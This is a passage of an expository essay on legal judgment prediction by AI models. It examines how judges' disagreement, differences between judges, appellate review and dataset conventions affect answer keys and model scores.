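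They then looked for these causes in the votes, with modest results. Judges disagreed slightly more when the accused state was an established democracy, with an average entropy of 0.51 against 0.48. (Using natural logarithms, as these figures do, a 6–1 vote has an entropy of 0.41.) They disagreed less in the Court's "key cases", perhaps because the Court prefers to choose judgments its members agreed on. The largest gap was between cases whose applicants the Court regarded as vulnerable, which averaged 0.62, and other cases, which averaged 0.50. Xu and colleagues report this gap as statistically significant, but their test statistic of 1.89 would ordinarily mean about a 6% chance of a gap that large arising by luck, not the 0.6% they give.

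They tested LegalBERT, a text classifier from 2020 that is tiny by current standards. It scored 69 out of 100 on an averaged F1 measure for the unanimous pairs in the test set and 54 for the 112 split ones, so cases that divided the judges were also harder for the model. But split cases did not get clearly harder for it as the division grew from a lone dissent to a near tie. The correlation between difficulty and division was only 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero.

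The model's probabilities also differed from the judges' votes by an average of 25 percentage points in unanimous cases and 41 in split ones. Training on soft labels only reduced the gap in split cases from 41.0 to 40.7 points. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, pulled all the probabilities toward 50% whether or not the judges had disagreed, so it cut the gap in split cases to 28 points but raised it in unanimous cases to 37.

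These results are too old to show what current models can do. No published study appears to have scored a current language model against Strasbourg vote shares. Demir ran a related pilot in which GPT-6 Luna had to choose a legal holding and state its confidence. Demir had removed the correct holding from some questions, so the right response was to abstain. The model still chose a holding on 60% of those questions, with an average confidence of 91%. The pilot tested missing answers, not divided judges, but it gives little reason to treat a model's stated confidence as a measure of how open a legal question is.

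### One unstable model and a divided bench

Another way to get a distribution from a model is to ask it the same question repeatedly. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme did this with 500 questions from US federal appeals, each of which had split a three-judge panel 2–1. They asked three models each question 20 times in identical words, with the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at zero. They counted a model as unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all name the same winner.

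| Model | Questions with unstable answers | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

They also tested OpenAI's o1 on 50 of the questions, with its temperature fixed at 1, and its answers were unstable on 14. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had only weighed the arguments differently. In one free-speech case, the outcome depended on whether a restriction on commercial activity went further than necessary, and the models sometimes concluded that it did and sometimes that it didn't.

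A model that gives 14 answers for one party and 6 for the other only weakly resembles a court that splits 14–6. Judges who disagree have usually each reached a settled view, and would presumably vote the same way the next day. The 20 answers all came from one model, and may differ because of something as trivial as the order in which a server adds up numbers. If instability reflected real legal doubt, the three models should also have been unstable on the same questions. All three were unstable on only 24 of the 500, about twice as many as chance would produce, and the correlations between their stability scores were between 0.12 and 0.18.

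A stable answer from a model also doesn't show that a case is easy. All 500 cases had divided the judges, yet Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times in almost nine out of ten of them. The experiment included no unanimous cases, so it cannot show whether models' answers vary more on split cases than on unanimous ones.

All four models are now old, and instability varies considerably between models. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 were nearly deterministic when asked to judge the same moral scenario repeatedly, and that DeepSeek was much less so. Scenarios on which a model gave inconsistent verdicts were also about twice as likely to get a new verdict when the researchers changed the description, so repeated questioning gives some indication of how robust a verdict is. Models can be inconsistent even at temperature zero.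 In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each of 50 pairs of chatbot answers ten times and gave the same verdict every time on 40 of them.

### Models compared with individual justices

Researchers can also use votes to see which judges a model agrees with. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, since updated with newer cases and models) asked 40 models to "pretend" to be a Supreme Court judge and decide 1,749 cases from 2006 to 2026. Individual votes were available for 1,444 of the cases. The researchers then placed models and justices on one scale from liberal to conservative, using a statistical method that infers positions from who votes with whom.

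Every model fell to the left of Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kennedy on the scale. GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.5 35B were among those closest to the center. A few small models were further left than Justice Jackson. One of them, Llama 3.2 1B, changed its answers when the researchers reordered the options, so its position may mean little. Most models agreed with Democratic and Republican appointees about equally often, because the two groups agree with each other in so many cases.

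In an ideologically divided case, an answer key based on the majority's decision depends partly on who sits on the Court. If a model sides with the three liberals against six conservatives, it is wrong under a hard label but gets some credit under a soft one. The individual votes show which justices its answer matches.

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models' answers on 32 contentious Supreme Court cases with the justices' vote shares, a public survey and the text used to train models. Between 1,500 and 2,158 people answered each survey question. For example, 53.6% of respondents, including 77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats, sided with the Court on whether states could ban religious gatherings during the Covid-19 pandemic. The researchers asked each model about each case 30 times, across six wordings, to obtain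 a distribution of its answers.

Most models' answers did not correlate significantly with public opinion. The answers of two versions of OLMo, a small open model, did correlate with the views in their training documents, at 0.57 and 0.63. But the comparison covered only 32 cases, and it relied on another language model, Llama 3 70B, to classify which side each document favored. A correlation also shows only that two sets of percentages rise and fall together. A model's support for the Court's side could be 30 points higher than the justices' in every case and still correlate perfectly with theirs.

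The two studies point to different sources for the models' leanings. Xu and colleagues emphasize the original training text and found no significant correlation between the leanings and the data used for later fine-tuning. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three models before and after the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a chatbot. The raw versions were mostly near the political center, and the chatbots were close to strong Democrats. Comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning is the better test of cause, but Aldahoul and colleagues took their questions from voter surveys, not court cases.

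Neither study rules out that models remember the rulings. In October 2026, *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* tested ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on 110 Supreme Court cases with one majority opinion and one dissent each. Without being told which justice to predict, the models gave the majority's answer 91% of the time. The study attributes this mostly to recall. Models had scored close to chance on Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's disguised cases, but those models were older.

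The study then gave the models a profile of an unnamed justice's legal philosophy, drawn from earlier opinions, and asked how that justice would answer. Accuracy on the dissenters rose from 9% to 41%, while accuracy on the majority authors fell from 91% to 83%. Overall accuracy rose from 50% to 62%. The models made some use of a judge's philosophy, but they still mostly gave the majority's answer.

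### Are votes like annotations?

Soft labels come from tasks where many people label the same item separately, such as judging whether one sentence implies another. The spread of their answers is informative because they work independently. Judges on a panel, however, talk to one another before they vote. In *The Effects of Collegiality on Judicial Decision Making*, the US appeals judge Edwards cites the legal scholar Evan Caminker's complaint that research has neglected how much colleagues' views influence each judge's vote. Judges' votes are correlated. *DRAssist* (2025) describes a program that predicted a US justice's vote correctly 83% of the time from the other eight votes and the justices' past record, ignoring what the case was about. Some of that correlation is harmless, since judges also agree when a case is clear. A dissent that survives discussion is also probably more considered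 than a hurried annotator's answer.

The larger difficulty is that a published vote can hide doubt. The Court of Justice of the European Union and France's Cour de cassation publish no dissents, so a case decided by one vote looks the same as a unanimous one. Strasbourg's three-judge committees, which handle routine cases, can give judgment only if all three judges agree. On other courts, judges may keep their objections to themselves. Urofsky's *Introduction* (2015) to an issue on Supreme Court history mentions "dissents that never appeared" and describes the locked notebooks in which justices recorded their private discussions. Votes can also overstate doubt. Xu and colleagues note that when Strasbourg finds a violation, the judge from the accused state dissents more often than other judges do. Those dissents may reflect the judge more than the case.

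Unanimity rates therefore mean different things in different courts. The US Supreme Court's rate was 42% in the 2024–25 term, down from half two years earlier, according to The Washington Times (2025). KRDO reported a rate of 43% after 50 decisions the following term, but eight were still to come and the last decisions of a term are rarely unanimous. Strasbourg's rate in SV-ECHR is 93%, but this doesn't show that its judges are more like-minded, because the American court mostly picks cases that have divided lower courts, while Strasbourg has to deal with many repetitive complaints. The American figure covers only argued cases, and Vladeck points out in *158. The Court's Unanimity is Greatly Exaggerated* that the full Court also ruled on more than a hundred emergency applications that term.

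Panels are also small. Seven judges can divide in only four ways, from 7–0 to 4–3, and one changed vote moves the soft label by 14 percentage points. If each judge independently had a 10% chance of dissenting, a panel of seven would still be unanimous 48% of the time (0.9⁷), so a 7–0 vote is weak evidence that no judge on the court would have disagreed. Estimating the real division would require many more votes per case than courts provide.

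### When a majority accepts every step but not the conclusion

Even a complete record of the votes on the outcome can misrepresent what the judges thought. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) gives the example of three judges hearing a breach of contract claim. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
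|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge Y | No | Yes | No |
| Judge Z | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose two of three judges find a contract and two find a breach, but only one finds both. If the court votes on each issue and applies the law to the results, the defendant is liable. If the judges vote only on the outcome, the defendant wins 2–1. Each judge is consistent, and the inconsistency appears only when the court combines their views. Kornhauser and Sager call this the *doctrinal paradox*. Their earlier article, *The One and the Many* (1993), proposed that the judges hold a "metavote" on which method of counting to use.

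A court can uphold a law even when most of its judges reject each argument for it. In *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co.* (1949), the US Supreme Court considered whether Congress could let residents of Washington, D.C., bring certain lawsuits in federal court as residents of a state can. Three justices said yes because of Congress's special powers over the capital. Two rejected that argument but said yes because the capital counted as a state for this purpose. Four rejected both arguments. The law survived 5–4, although six justices rejected the first argument and seven rejected the second. Vladeck describes the decision's math as "strange but true", and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Wild voting paradox case in the 3rd Circuit* discusses a later example from a federal appeals court.

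A justice's vote can even contradict the justice's own reasoning. *A Tale of Two Vote Switches* examines two Supreme Court cases from June 2021 in which justices wrote or joined an opinion whose logic led to one result, then voted for the other. One was *Borden v. United States*, about whether a reckless crime can count as a "violent felony" that lengthens a later sentence.

In the contract case, a model that found a contract, found a breach and answered "liable" would agree with most of the judges on both issues but be marked wrong under a hard label. A soft label on the outcome would give it credit for one vote in three, but wouldn't show that a majority agreed with each of its premises. Separate soft labels for each issue would show that, but not how many judges said yes to both. If two judges in three find a contract and two in three find a breach, the share who find the defendant liable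 could be one third, as here, or two thirds, if the same two judges said yes both times. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs each judge's answer on every issue. When a court votes only on the outcome, readers often have to work out those answers from the opinions.

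## Would another judge have decided the same case differently?

One judge decides most cases alone, so there are no panel votes to compare. To test directly whether a colleague would have ruled differently, a researcher would need both judges to decide the same case, which courts almost never arrange. But many courts assign cases to judges at random, which is nearly as useful.

Suppose a clerk randomly assigns 500 asylum claims to each of two judges. With only ten claims each, one judge could easily get an unusually strong batch, but with 500 the two groups will be much alike in strength and in everything else, including things nobody recorded. If one judge then grants 20% and the other 60%, the gap must come from the judges. Samaha (2009), in *Randomization in Adjudication*, describes such lotteries as "a natural experiment on the determinants of judicial behavior".

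### From grant rates to disagreement

*Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (Fischman, 2014) shows that two judges' grant rates give only a range for how often they would decide the same case differently, which it calls *inconsistency*. Two judges who each grant half of all claims might grant the same half or opposite halves.

Take the judges who grant 20% and 60%, and imagine that both decide the same 100 claims. The lenient judge grants 60. The strict judge grants only 20, so at least 40 of those 60 are claims the strict judge denies. They therefore differ on at least 40. For the maximum, note that they can differ on a claim only if one of them grants it. They make 80 grants between them, so they differ on at most 80 claims, which happens if they never grant the same one. If their grants add up to more than 100, the same reasoning applies to their denials.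 For grant rates p and q, the share of cases on which they differ, d, satisfies

|p − q| ≤ d ≤ min(p + q, 2 − p − q)

This range also limits the score of a model that doesn't know which judge has the case, because such a model can give only one answer per claim. Where the judges agree, its answer can be right whoever gets the claim. Where they differ, its answer matches one judge and not the other, so with random assignment it will match the actual ruling about half the time. The best possible accuracy is therefore 1 − d/2:

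| | Least disagreement | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both grant | 20% | 0% |
| Only the strict judge grants | 0% | 20% |
| Only the lenient judge grants | 40% | 60% |
| Both deny | 40% | 20% |
| Judges differ (d) | 40% | 80% |
| Best score without knowing the judge | 80% | 60% |

The 60% at the bottom right is also the majority baseline, since the two judges together deny 60% of claims. In that situation, a model that understood the law, the facts and both judges' habits perfectly, but didn't know which judge had the case, would do no better than one that always answered "denied". If it did know, it could in principle score 100% in either column. A model that beats the ceiling over many cases is presumably using information in the text about the judge or the ruling.

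The real ceiling is probably lower, because this arithmetic assumes that a judge would always decide a given case the same way. Norris, an economist, models judges as seeing the strength of each claim with some error, so a judge can be erratic as well as strict or lenient. Knowing the judge's name doesn't help an AI model predict these errors.

How often two judges disagree, within the range their overall voting rates allow, depends on whether they see the same claims as strong. Fischman checked this with two US Supreme Court justices, whose votes on the same cases are public. In the 2000 to 2009 terms, Justice Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Justice Ginsburg 62%, so they had to disagree in at least 33% of cases and could have disagreed in up to 91%. They disagreed in 41%, not far above the minimum.

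Other judges may disagree more often than the minimum implied by their approval rates. That minimum assumes that the lenient judge would grant every claim the strict judge would grant. *Judicial Errors*, a study of Canadian refugee appeals, tested that assumption and rejected it. Using the fact that appeals pass through several stages, it found that judges disagree on at least 17% of appeals, two and a half times the minimum that existing methods gave. The average approval rate was only 14%. If two typical judges each approve 14% of appeals and disagree on at least 17%, they both approve at most 5.5%, so a second judge would confirm fewer than four in ten of the first judge's approvals.

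Settlements could also increase disagreement among judges. Fischman points out that if the parties settle the clear cases and only close ones go to court, judges who would rank the full range of disputes similarly may not agree at all on how to rank the ones that remain.

### Asylum claims

The largest gaps on record come from US immigration courts, whose judges work for the Justice Department and decide, among other things, whether an applicant for asylum has a well-founded fear of persecution. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, studied decisions from January 2000 to August 2004. Within each court, administrators distributed nearly all cases without regard to their merits. The comparison is therefore between judges in the same court ruling on applicants from the same country. The last column applies Fischman's formula to their figures:

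| Court and applicants | A strict judge granted | A lenient judge granted | They would differ on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, Colombians | 5% | 88% | 83–93% |
| New York, Albanians | 5% | 96% | 91–99% |
| San Francisco, Indians | 3% | 84% | 81–87% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 81% | 72–90% |

Luck cannot explain gaps this large. The Los Angeles court granted 36% of Chinese claims on average, and its strict judge decided 117 of them. A judge of average severity deciding that many claims would usually have a grant rate within nine percentage points of 36%, but this judge's rate was 27 points below it. These pairs of judges are extreme but not isolated. Half of the Miami judges granted Colombian claims at more than one and a half times the court's average rate or less than half of it.

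Fischman applied the method to a whole court, using 2,593 claims by Chinese applicants in New York in 2003. The judges' grant rates ranged from 2% to 89%, with no cluster in the middle. Two judges chosen at random would have differed on between 28.8% and 51.7% of claims. Fischman calculates that if every claim had one correct answer, at least 20% of the rulings were wrong. The same calculation applies to any fixed list of answers, so a model that didn't know which judge had decided each claim could be expected to match at most about 80% of the rulings. If none of the rulings were wrong, the law must have left the outcome open in at least 84% of the claims.

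These comparisons depend on cases being assigned to judges at random. *The Judge Variable* summarizes a later asylum study, by Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta, which compared three judges with high grant rates and three with low ones. Minors and other vulnerable applicants had gone disproportionately to the judges with low grant rates. With only six judges, this imbalance could reflect which courts they sat in. But if the same imbalance occurs within a court, a judge's grant rate partly reflects the cases that judge received.

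Recent gaps between judges are as wide as the old ones. TRAC, a nonprofit project that publishes immigration court records, compares judges' decisions over six years. Its *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports that judges in San Francisco granted between 4.8% and 97.1% of claims, and judges in New York between 2.6% and 92.4%. These ranges are weaker evidence than those in *Refugee Roulette* because they combine applicants of all nationalities and years with different policies. A judge's rate also depends on the court. TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* reports that one judge denied just under 14% of claims in San Francisco but almost 95% after moving to Cleveland.

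The Trump administration has since replaced much of the bench. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that 279 judges were fired or resigned in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, 38% of those employed just before. Of the 130 judges who stayed and decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three quarters denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, and their denial rates rose by an average of 33 percentage points. The label on an asylum case therefore depends on the year as well as the judge.

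In June 2026, judges granted asylum in 5.5% of cases and denied it in 94.1%. With so few grants, two typical judges could differ on at most about 11% of claims. A model that always answered "denied" would have matched the ruling 94% of the time. The ceiling on a model's score has risen because judges now deny nearly every claim, which doesn't show that they have become better at recognizing refugees.

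### Prison sentences

Criminal sentences vary in length, so researchers compare judges' average sentences instead of their grant rates. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), whom Fischman cites, compared US federal judges with similar caseloads before and after national sentencing guidelines took effect in 1987. Before the guidelines, the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. In the early years of the guidelines, the gap fell to about 11%, or 3.9 months.

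These gaps look small beside the asylum figures, but they are differences between judges' averages, so they give only a minimum for how much judges disagree about individual cases. If one judge is harsh on drug dealers and lenient on fraudsters, and another is the reverse, their average sentences could be identical even though they disagree about every defendant.

### Models that know the judge

If judges decide similar cases differently, a model should predict rulings better when it is given the judge's identity. In *The Judge Variable*, the legal scholar Guillaume Zambrano tested this on 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts about where a child should live after the parents separate. French law lists factors for judges to consider but doesn't rank or weigh them, so judges have wide discretion to weigh them in their own way. Zambrano used a language model, Llama 3.3, to extract the outcome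 of each ruling (mother, father or shared) and about thirty facts, such as what each parent had asked for and whether they lived near the school. He then trained simpler programs to predict the outcome from those facts.

Zambrano trained a "specialist" program for each of 13 judges, using only that judge's rulings, and a "generalist" on 11,975 rulings by other judges. Reusing judges' names to compare or predict their decisions is a crime in France, punishable by up to five years in prison, so Zambrano replaced each name with a word from the dictionary.

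The best specialist had an averaged F1 score of 92.85 out of 100, against 82.63 for the best generalist. But these two scores come from different algorithms and different cases. The first is for 63 rulings by a single judge, and the second is for 2,376 rulings by many others. In a second run with the same algorithm, the generalist scored 88.59 on that judge's rulings and the specialist only 86.54. Zambrano also published the scores needed for a fairer comparison, in which both programs use the same algorithm on the same judge's rulings:

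| Algorithm | Judges for whom the specialist did better | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 13 of 13 | 5.3 |
| XGBoost | 9 of 13 | 2.9 |
| Support vector classifier | 9 of 13 | 5.8 |

So knowing the judge added about three to six points. Part of that gain may have come from a specialist learning about local families or the habits of a particular court, rather than about the judge, because the judges sat in different cities and did not draw their cases from a common pool.

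Siblings may also have skewed the comparison in the specialists' favor. The 18,937 rulings come from only 10,306 cases, because each child counts separately, and the test sets appear to be a random fifth of each judge's rulings, not of the cases. If so, a specialist could have trained on the ruling about one child and been tested on the ruling about a brother or sister. The generalist did not have this advantage with the 13 judges. But it learned from 15 to 39 times as many rulings as each specialist, so the comparison may also understate how much knowing the judge would help a program with plenty of data.

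A small gain is plausible here, because these judges were much more alike than the asylum judges. Each judge chose the mother's home for between 58% and 75% of children, and the parents' requests and the child's wishes were the most useful facts for predicting each judge's decisions.

Zambrano also describes an earlier experiment on the European Court of Human Rights, in which a program predicted 65% of outcomes from the judges' surnames alone. But the Court doesn't assign judges purely at random. The judge elected for the accused state normally sits on the case, so the surnames also indicate which state is accused.

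### Is the average judge right?

When judges differ, a researcher could use their average as the answer key. Perry, Elyoseph and Solomon (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, compared the sentences chosen by 123 retired judges with those chosen by GPT, Gemini and Claude in two fictional cases involving rape and violence. When many judges decide the same case, researchers can see their disagreement directly, which they never can in ordinary court records.

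The models' sentences varied much less than the judges', and every model was closer to the judges' average than the judges were. Perry and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence and call the average a "conservative benchmark". They argue that a model that beats the judges even on this minimal standard is closer to any plausible correct sentence, so well-prompted models can be more accurate than judges.

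The argument is partly sound. A sentence exactly at the judges' average is never further from the correct one than the judges are on average, because the errors of judges who are too harsh and too mild partly cancel out. But this isn't guaranteed for a sentence that is merely close to the average. Suppose five judges choose 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 years, and a model chooses 11. The judges are on average 2.4 years from their mean of 10, and the model is 1 year from it. But if the correct sentence is 6 years, the judges are off by 4 years on average and the model by 5.

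Averaging also reduces only the errors that differ from judge to judge. Averaging across 123 judges shrinks independent errors to about an eleventh of their usual size (√123 ≈ 11), but leaves a bias that all the judges share unchanged. Judges who trained in the same system and read the same precedents could well share one. If they are all four years too harsh, a model that has learned the usual sentence from published cases will be about four years too harsh as well. It would still be somewhat useful because it would treat defendants more consistently than the judges do, but its sentences would be too long. Two cases are also too few to show whether the models respond to the right differences between crimes.

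Fischman gives the extreme example of a court whose two judges decide every case wrongly and in the same way. If a third judge joins and decides every case correctly, the court's error rate falls but its inconsistency rises, and an answer key based on the majority would mark the new judge wrong every time. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues make a similar point about asylum, where a judge who grants far more claims than the rest of the court may be the one deciding them fairly.

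## Which court's answer counts when a ruling is appealed?

Two trial judges rarely decide the same case, but a second set of judges can review it when the losing side appeals. If the two courts disagree, the case has two official answers, and a researcher who wants one label has to choose. The higher court's answer may not be the better label, because that court has usually answered a different question. The trial judge decides who should win, while the appeals court decides whether the trial judge made a mistake of a kind it may correct.

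### What an appeal decides

The *standard of review* determines how serious the mistake must be. American federal courts mainly use three standards. For questions of law, such as what a statute means, appeals judges use *review afresh* (lawyers say "de novo"), in which they decide the point themselves and give no weight to the trial judge's view.

*Review for clear error* applies to a trial judge's findings of fact. The Supreme Court held in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985) that if the evidence allows two plausible readings, the trial judge's choice between them cannot be clear error, even if the appeals judges would have chosen the other reading. A federal appeals court said in 1988 that a finding must be more than "just maybe or probably wrong" to be clearly erroneous.

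*Review for abuse of discretion* applies to choices the law leaves to the trial judge, such as the length of a sentence or whether to admit late evidence. Appeals judges ask only whether the choice was within reasonable limits.

Suppose the judge in a car crash lawsuit rules that the injured driver sued in time, finds that the other driver ran a red light, and refuses to hear an expert the defense named too late. If three appeals judges think the judge misread the law on time limits, they reverse. But suppose they agree about the time limit, think the other driver probably had a green light, and would have heard the expert themselves. They will probably affirm, because a probable mistake about the light is not a clear error and a reasonable judge could have turned the expert away. The label will be "affirmed", although all three judges doubt the finding the case depended on.

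Appeals courts also overlook *harmless* errors, those that made no difference to the result, and mostly refuse to consider arguments that the losing side didn't raise at trial. So "affirmed" often means only that the ruling wasn't wrong enough to overturn. "Reversed" can mislead too, since the appeals court may only order a new trial, which the same side may win again.

### How often higher courts reverse

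The federal appeals courts reversed in 7.9% of the about 21,700 appeals they decided on the merits in the year to September 30, 2025, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-5*. The rate ranged from 3.9% for prisoners' petitions against the federal government to 11.5% for private lawsuits not brought by prisoners. The overall rate was 8.6% in 2015, according to *Federal Appeals Court Reversal Rates Show Disparities* (Stanzione, 2016), so it has changed little in a decade.

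These official figures count a partial reversal as an affirmance, so the judges found something to correct in more than 7.9% of appeals. The figures also include at least one outlier, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., which reversed in 153 of its 176 criminal appeals, or 87%. Without that court, the national reversal rate for criminal appeals would be 5.4% instead of 7.5%. U.S. Courts gives no reason, but in January 2025 President Trump pardoned nearly everyone convicted over the 2021 attack on the Capitol, while many of their appeals were pending there. If the pardons are the explanation, most of that court's reversals did not correct a trial judge's mistake.

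The Supreme Court reverses far more often. Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates* puts the Court's reversal rate at 74.6% for the 2024–25 term and 71.4% since 2007. According to Feldman, *petitioners*, the parties who ask the Court to review a ruling, have historically won at least 66% of the time.

This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because the cases a court decides differ from those it doesn't. It doesn't mean that appeals judges make nine times as many mistakes as trial judges. An appeals court must handle every appeal that a party properly brings, including hopeless ones. The Supreme Court receives 7,000 to 8,000 petitions a year and takes a case only if four of the nine justices want to. Ballotpedia's *Robe & Gavel* (2026) counts 68 rulings in the 2025–26 term, about one for every hundred petitions.

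The justices have little reason to spend months on a case just to agree with the court below. Feldman mentions a theory that they have more to gain by overturning a decision than by upholding it. When they step in because lower courts have disagreed, at least one of those courts must have been wrong. In a few cases they reverse without hearing argument. Vladeck, in *The Term of the Summary Reversal*, counts eight such rulings by June 2026, compared with two in the whole previous term.

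Other courts that choose their cases show the same pattern. The Texas Supreme Court, which chooses most of its cases, reversed in 75.8% of the cases argued before it in 2025–26, according to Gibson Dunn's *Texas Supreme Court Statistics*.

A model that has learned how often the Supreme Court reverses will therefore predict far too many reversals in an ordinary appeals court. Appeals courts also often have the final word on the law in their regions, because the Supreme Court takes so few cases (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Courts of Appeals*, 2026).

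### The rulings nobody reviewed

Reversals reveal only some of the mistakes in trial rulings. For example, if the losing parties appeal 100 of 1,000 rulings and the appeals court correctly reverses 10, the known errors are 10% of the rulings it reviewed and 1% of all rulings. The error rate among the 900 unappealed rulings is unknown.

It may be lower than 10%, because people are more likely to appeal when they can point to a mistake. But appeals cost money, and someone without a lawyer may never learn that the judge got the law wrong, so it could also be higher. The 90 affirmed rulings may include mistakes as well, if the appeals court thought them too small to correct. All three rows of this table fit the same court records:

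| Assumption | Wrong, of 100 appealed | Wrong, of 900 not appealed | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the reversed rulings were wrong | 10 | 0 | 1% |
| Unappealed rulings were wrong as often as appealed ones | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| The same, but the appeals court also let 20 wrong rulings stand | 30 | 270 | 30% |

This affects a model's score. Suppose the answer key holds the last court's answer in all 1,000 cases. A model that always agrees with the trial judge scores 99%, since it misses only the ten reversals. A better model spots 60 wrong rulings, including those ten, and agrees with the trial judge on the rest. It scores only 95%, because the key lists the 50 mistakes that no court corrected as correct answers.

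### Two Strasbourg answers to one complaint

In *Lautsi v. Italy*, two panels of the same court gave opposite answers. Soile Lautsi's sons went to a state school in northern Italy where a crucifix hung on the classroom wall. Lautsi objected, lost in the Italian courts and complained to Strasbourg. In November 2009, a seven-judge Chamber held unanimously that Italy had violated parents' right to have their children taught in line with their own convictions, read together with freedom of religion. At Italy's request, the case went to the seventeen-judge Grand Chamber, which rehears a few exceptional cases. In March 2011, it found no violation, by 15 votes to 2. It called a crucifix on a wall "an essentially passive symbol" and, as in *Handyside*, left the decision to the state's margin of appreciation.

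The Grand Chamber deferred to Italy but not to the Chamber, whose judgment it replaced. The two panels therefore answered the same question, which an American trial court and appeals court often don't. No judge sat on both panels, so 24 Strasbourg judges ruled on the complaint. Nine found a violation and fifteen did not. What a dataset records depends on its convention:

| Convention | Label for *Lautsi* |
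|---|---|
| Last judgment only | No violation |
| First Strasbourg judgment only | Violation |
| Each judgment as a separate item | Violation (2009), no violation (2011) |
| Soft label from the last court's votes | 12% violation, 88% no violation |
| Soft label from all 24 judges | 37.5% violation, 62.5% no violation |
| Whether the side that asked for review won | Yes |

The 2009 judgment would count as undetermined under the Grand Chamber-only rule of *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*. If a dataset includes both judgments as separate items, a model that answers consistently gets exactly one of them right. It could get both right only if it had memorized the case or relied on cues in how each panel described it.

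### What the Indian datasets ask

The main Indian datasets use a version of the last convention in the table. ILDC, the Supreme Court collection by Malik and colleagues, labels each appeal "accepted" or "rejected". *Legal Judgment Reimagined* (Nigam, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two labels for PredEx, a set of 15,222 cases from the Supreme Court and the High Courts below it. *NYAYAANUMANA and INLEGALLLAMA* also has a two-label version.

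These labels show whether the court let an earlier ruling stand, not who was right at trial. Suppose two people each committed a robbery, and the Supreme Court decides both cases correctly. One trial court convicted the first robber, who appeals, so the label is "rejected". Another trial court acquitted the second robber, and the state appeals, so the label is "accepted". Both robbers are guilty, but the labels are opposite because different sides appealed.

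The share of accepted cases also varies by court. Among the *NYAYAANUMANA* cases from January 2020 to April 2024, it was 68% in the Supreme Court, 53% in the High Courts and 47% in tribunals. The Supreme Court's rate may be high partly because, like the court in Washington, it hears many appeals only after giving permission. The collection also includes district courts, which hear many cases for the first time, so "accepted" there may refer to a claim that no earlier court had ruled on.

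A model can hardly judge whether to change a ruling without knowing what it was. Nigam, Deroy and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario*, tested this on ILDC with GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model. Given the facts, statutes and precedents, it had an F1 score of 0.70. Adding the lower courts' rulings raised the score to 0.72, and adding the lawyers' arguments raised it to 0.74.

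The human baseline for ILDC comes from five legal experts, a law professor and students, who each read the same 56 cases and predicted the outcomes. They each matched the Court in 50 to 55 cases, an average of 94%. They also agreed closely with one another (multi-rater kappa of 0.82). Their mistakes mostly came from reading the legal language differently. One case confused readers because the Court had accepted an earlier appeal and was now rejecting a request to review that decision.

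The dataset omits only the end of each document, where the Court states its decision, so the experts could read much of the Court's reasoning. The 94% therefore measures how accurately trained readers can predict the decision from the rest of the judgment, not how often Indian lawyers and judges reach the same result. The programs of the time seem to have relied on the Court's reasoning too. Several did best when given only the last few hundred words of the remaining text, and the best program scored 78% on the full test set.

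*Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026) describes a more recent system. It extracts the decisions mentioned in the text, keeps those made by the court hearing the appeal, summarizes that court's ruling, and compares the summary with what the appellant wanted. Using GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, the system correctly predicted the outcome in 45 of the same 56 cases (80.4%) and in 81.6% of the PredEx test set, where half the appeals succeeded. Without the extraction step, accuracy on the 56 cases fell to 71.7%. A newer model would probably score higher, but much of the gain could come from reading the court's reasoning better rather than from judging appeals better.

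### First answer, last answer or all of them

Justice Robert Jackson gave a famous argument for distrusting the last answer in *Brown v. Allen* (1953), a case about when federal courts may re-examine state convictions. He wrote that the Supreme Court was "infallible only because we are final". He argued that reversal by a higher court doesn't prove that justice is better done, and that if there were a super-Supreme Court, it would reverse many of the Supreme Court's own reversals of state courts. *Lautsi* illustrates the point, because if Italy had accepted the 2009 judgment, that judgment would have become final after three months and "violation" would have been the last court's answer.

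One argument for using the higher court's answer is that higher courts are better at some questions. They have more judges and can spend longer on a few disputed points of law. If three judges each had an independent 70% chance of being right, their majority would be right 78% of the time. With nine judges, it would be right 90% of the time. Real judges are not independent, so the gain is smaller, but there is probably some. On questions of fact, the trial judge often has the advantage because he or she saw the witnesses, while the appeals judges have only a transcript. This is one reason appeals courts defer to trial courts on facts but not on law.

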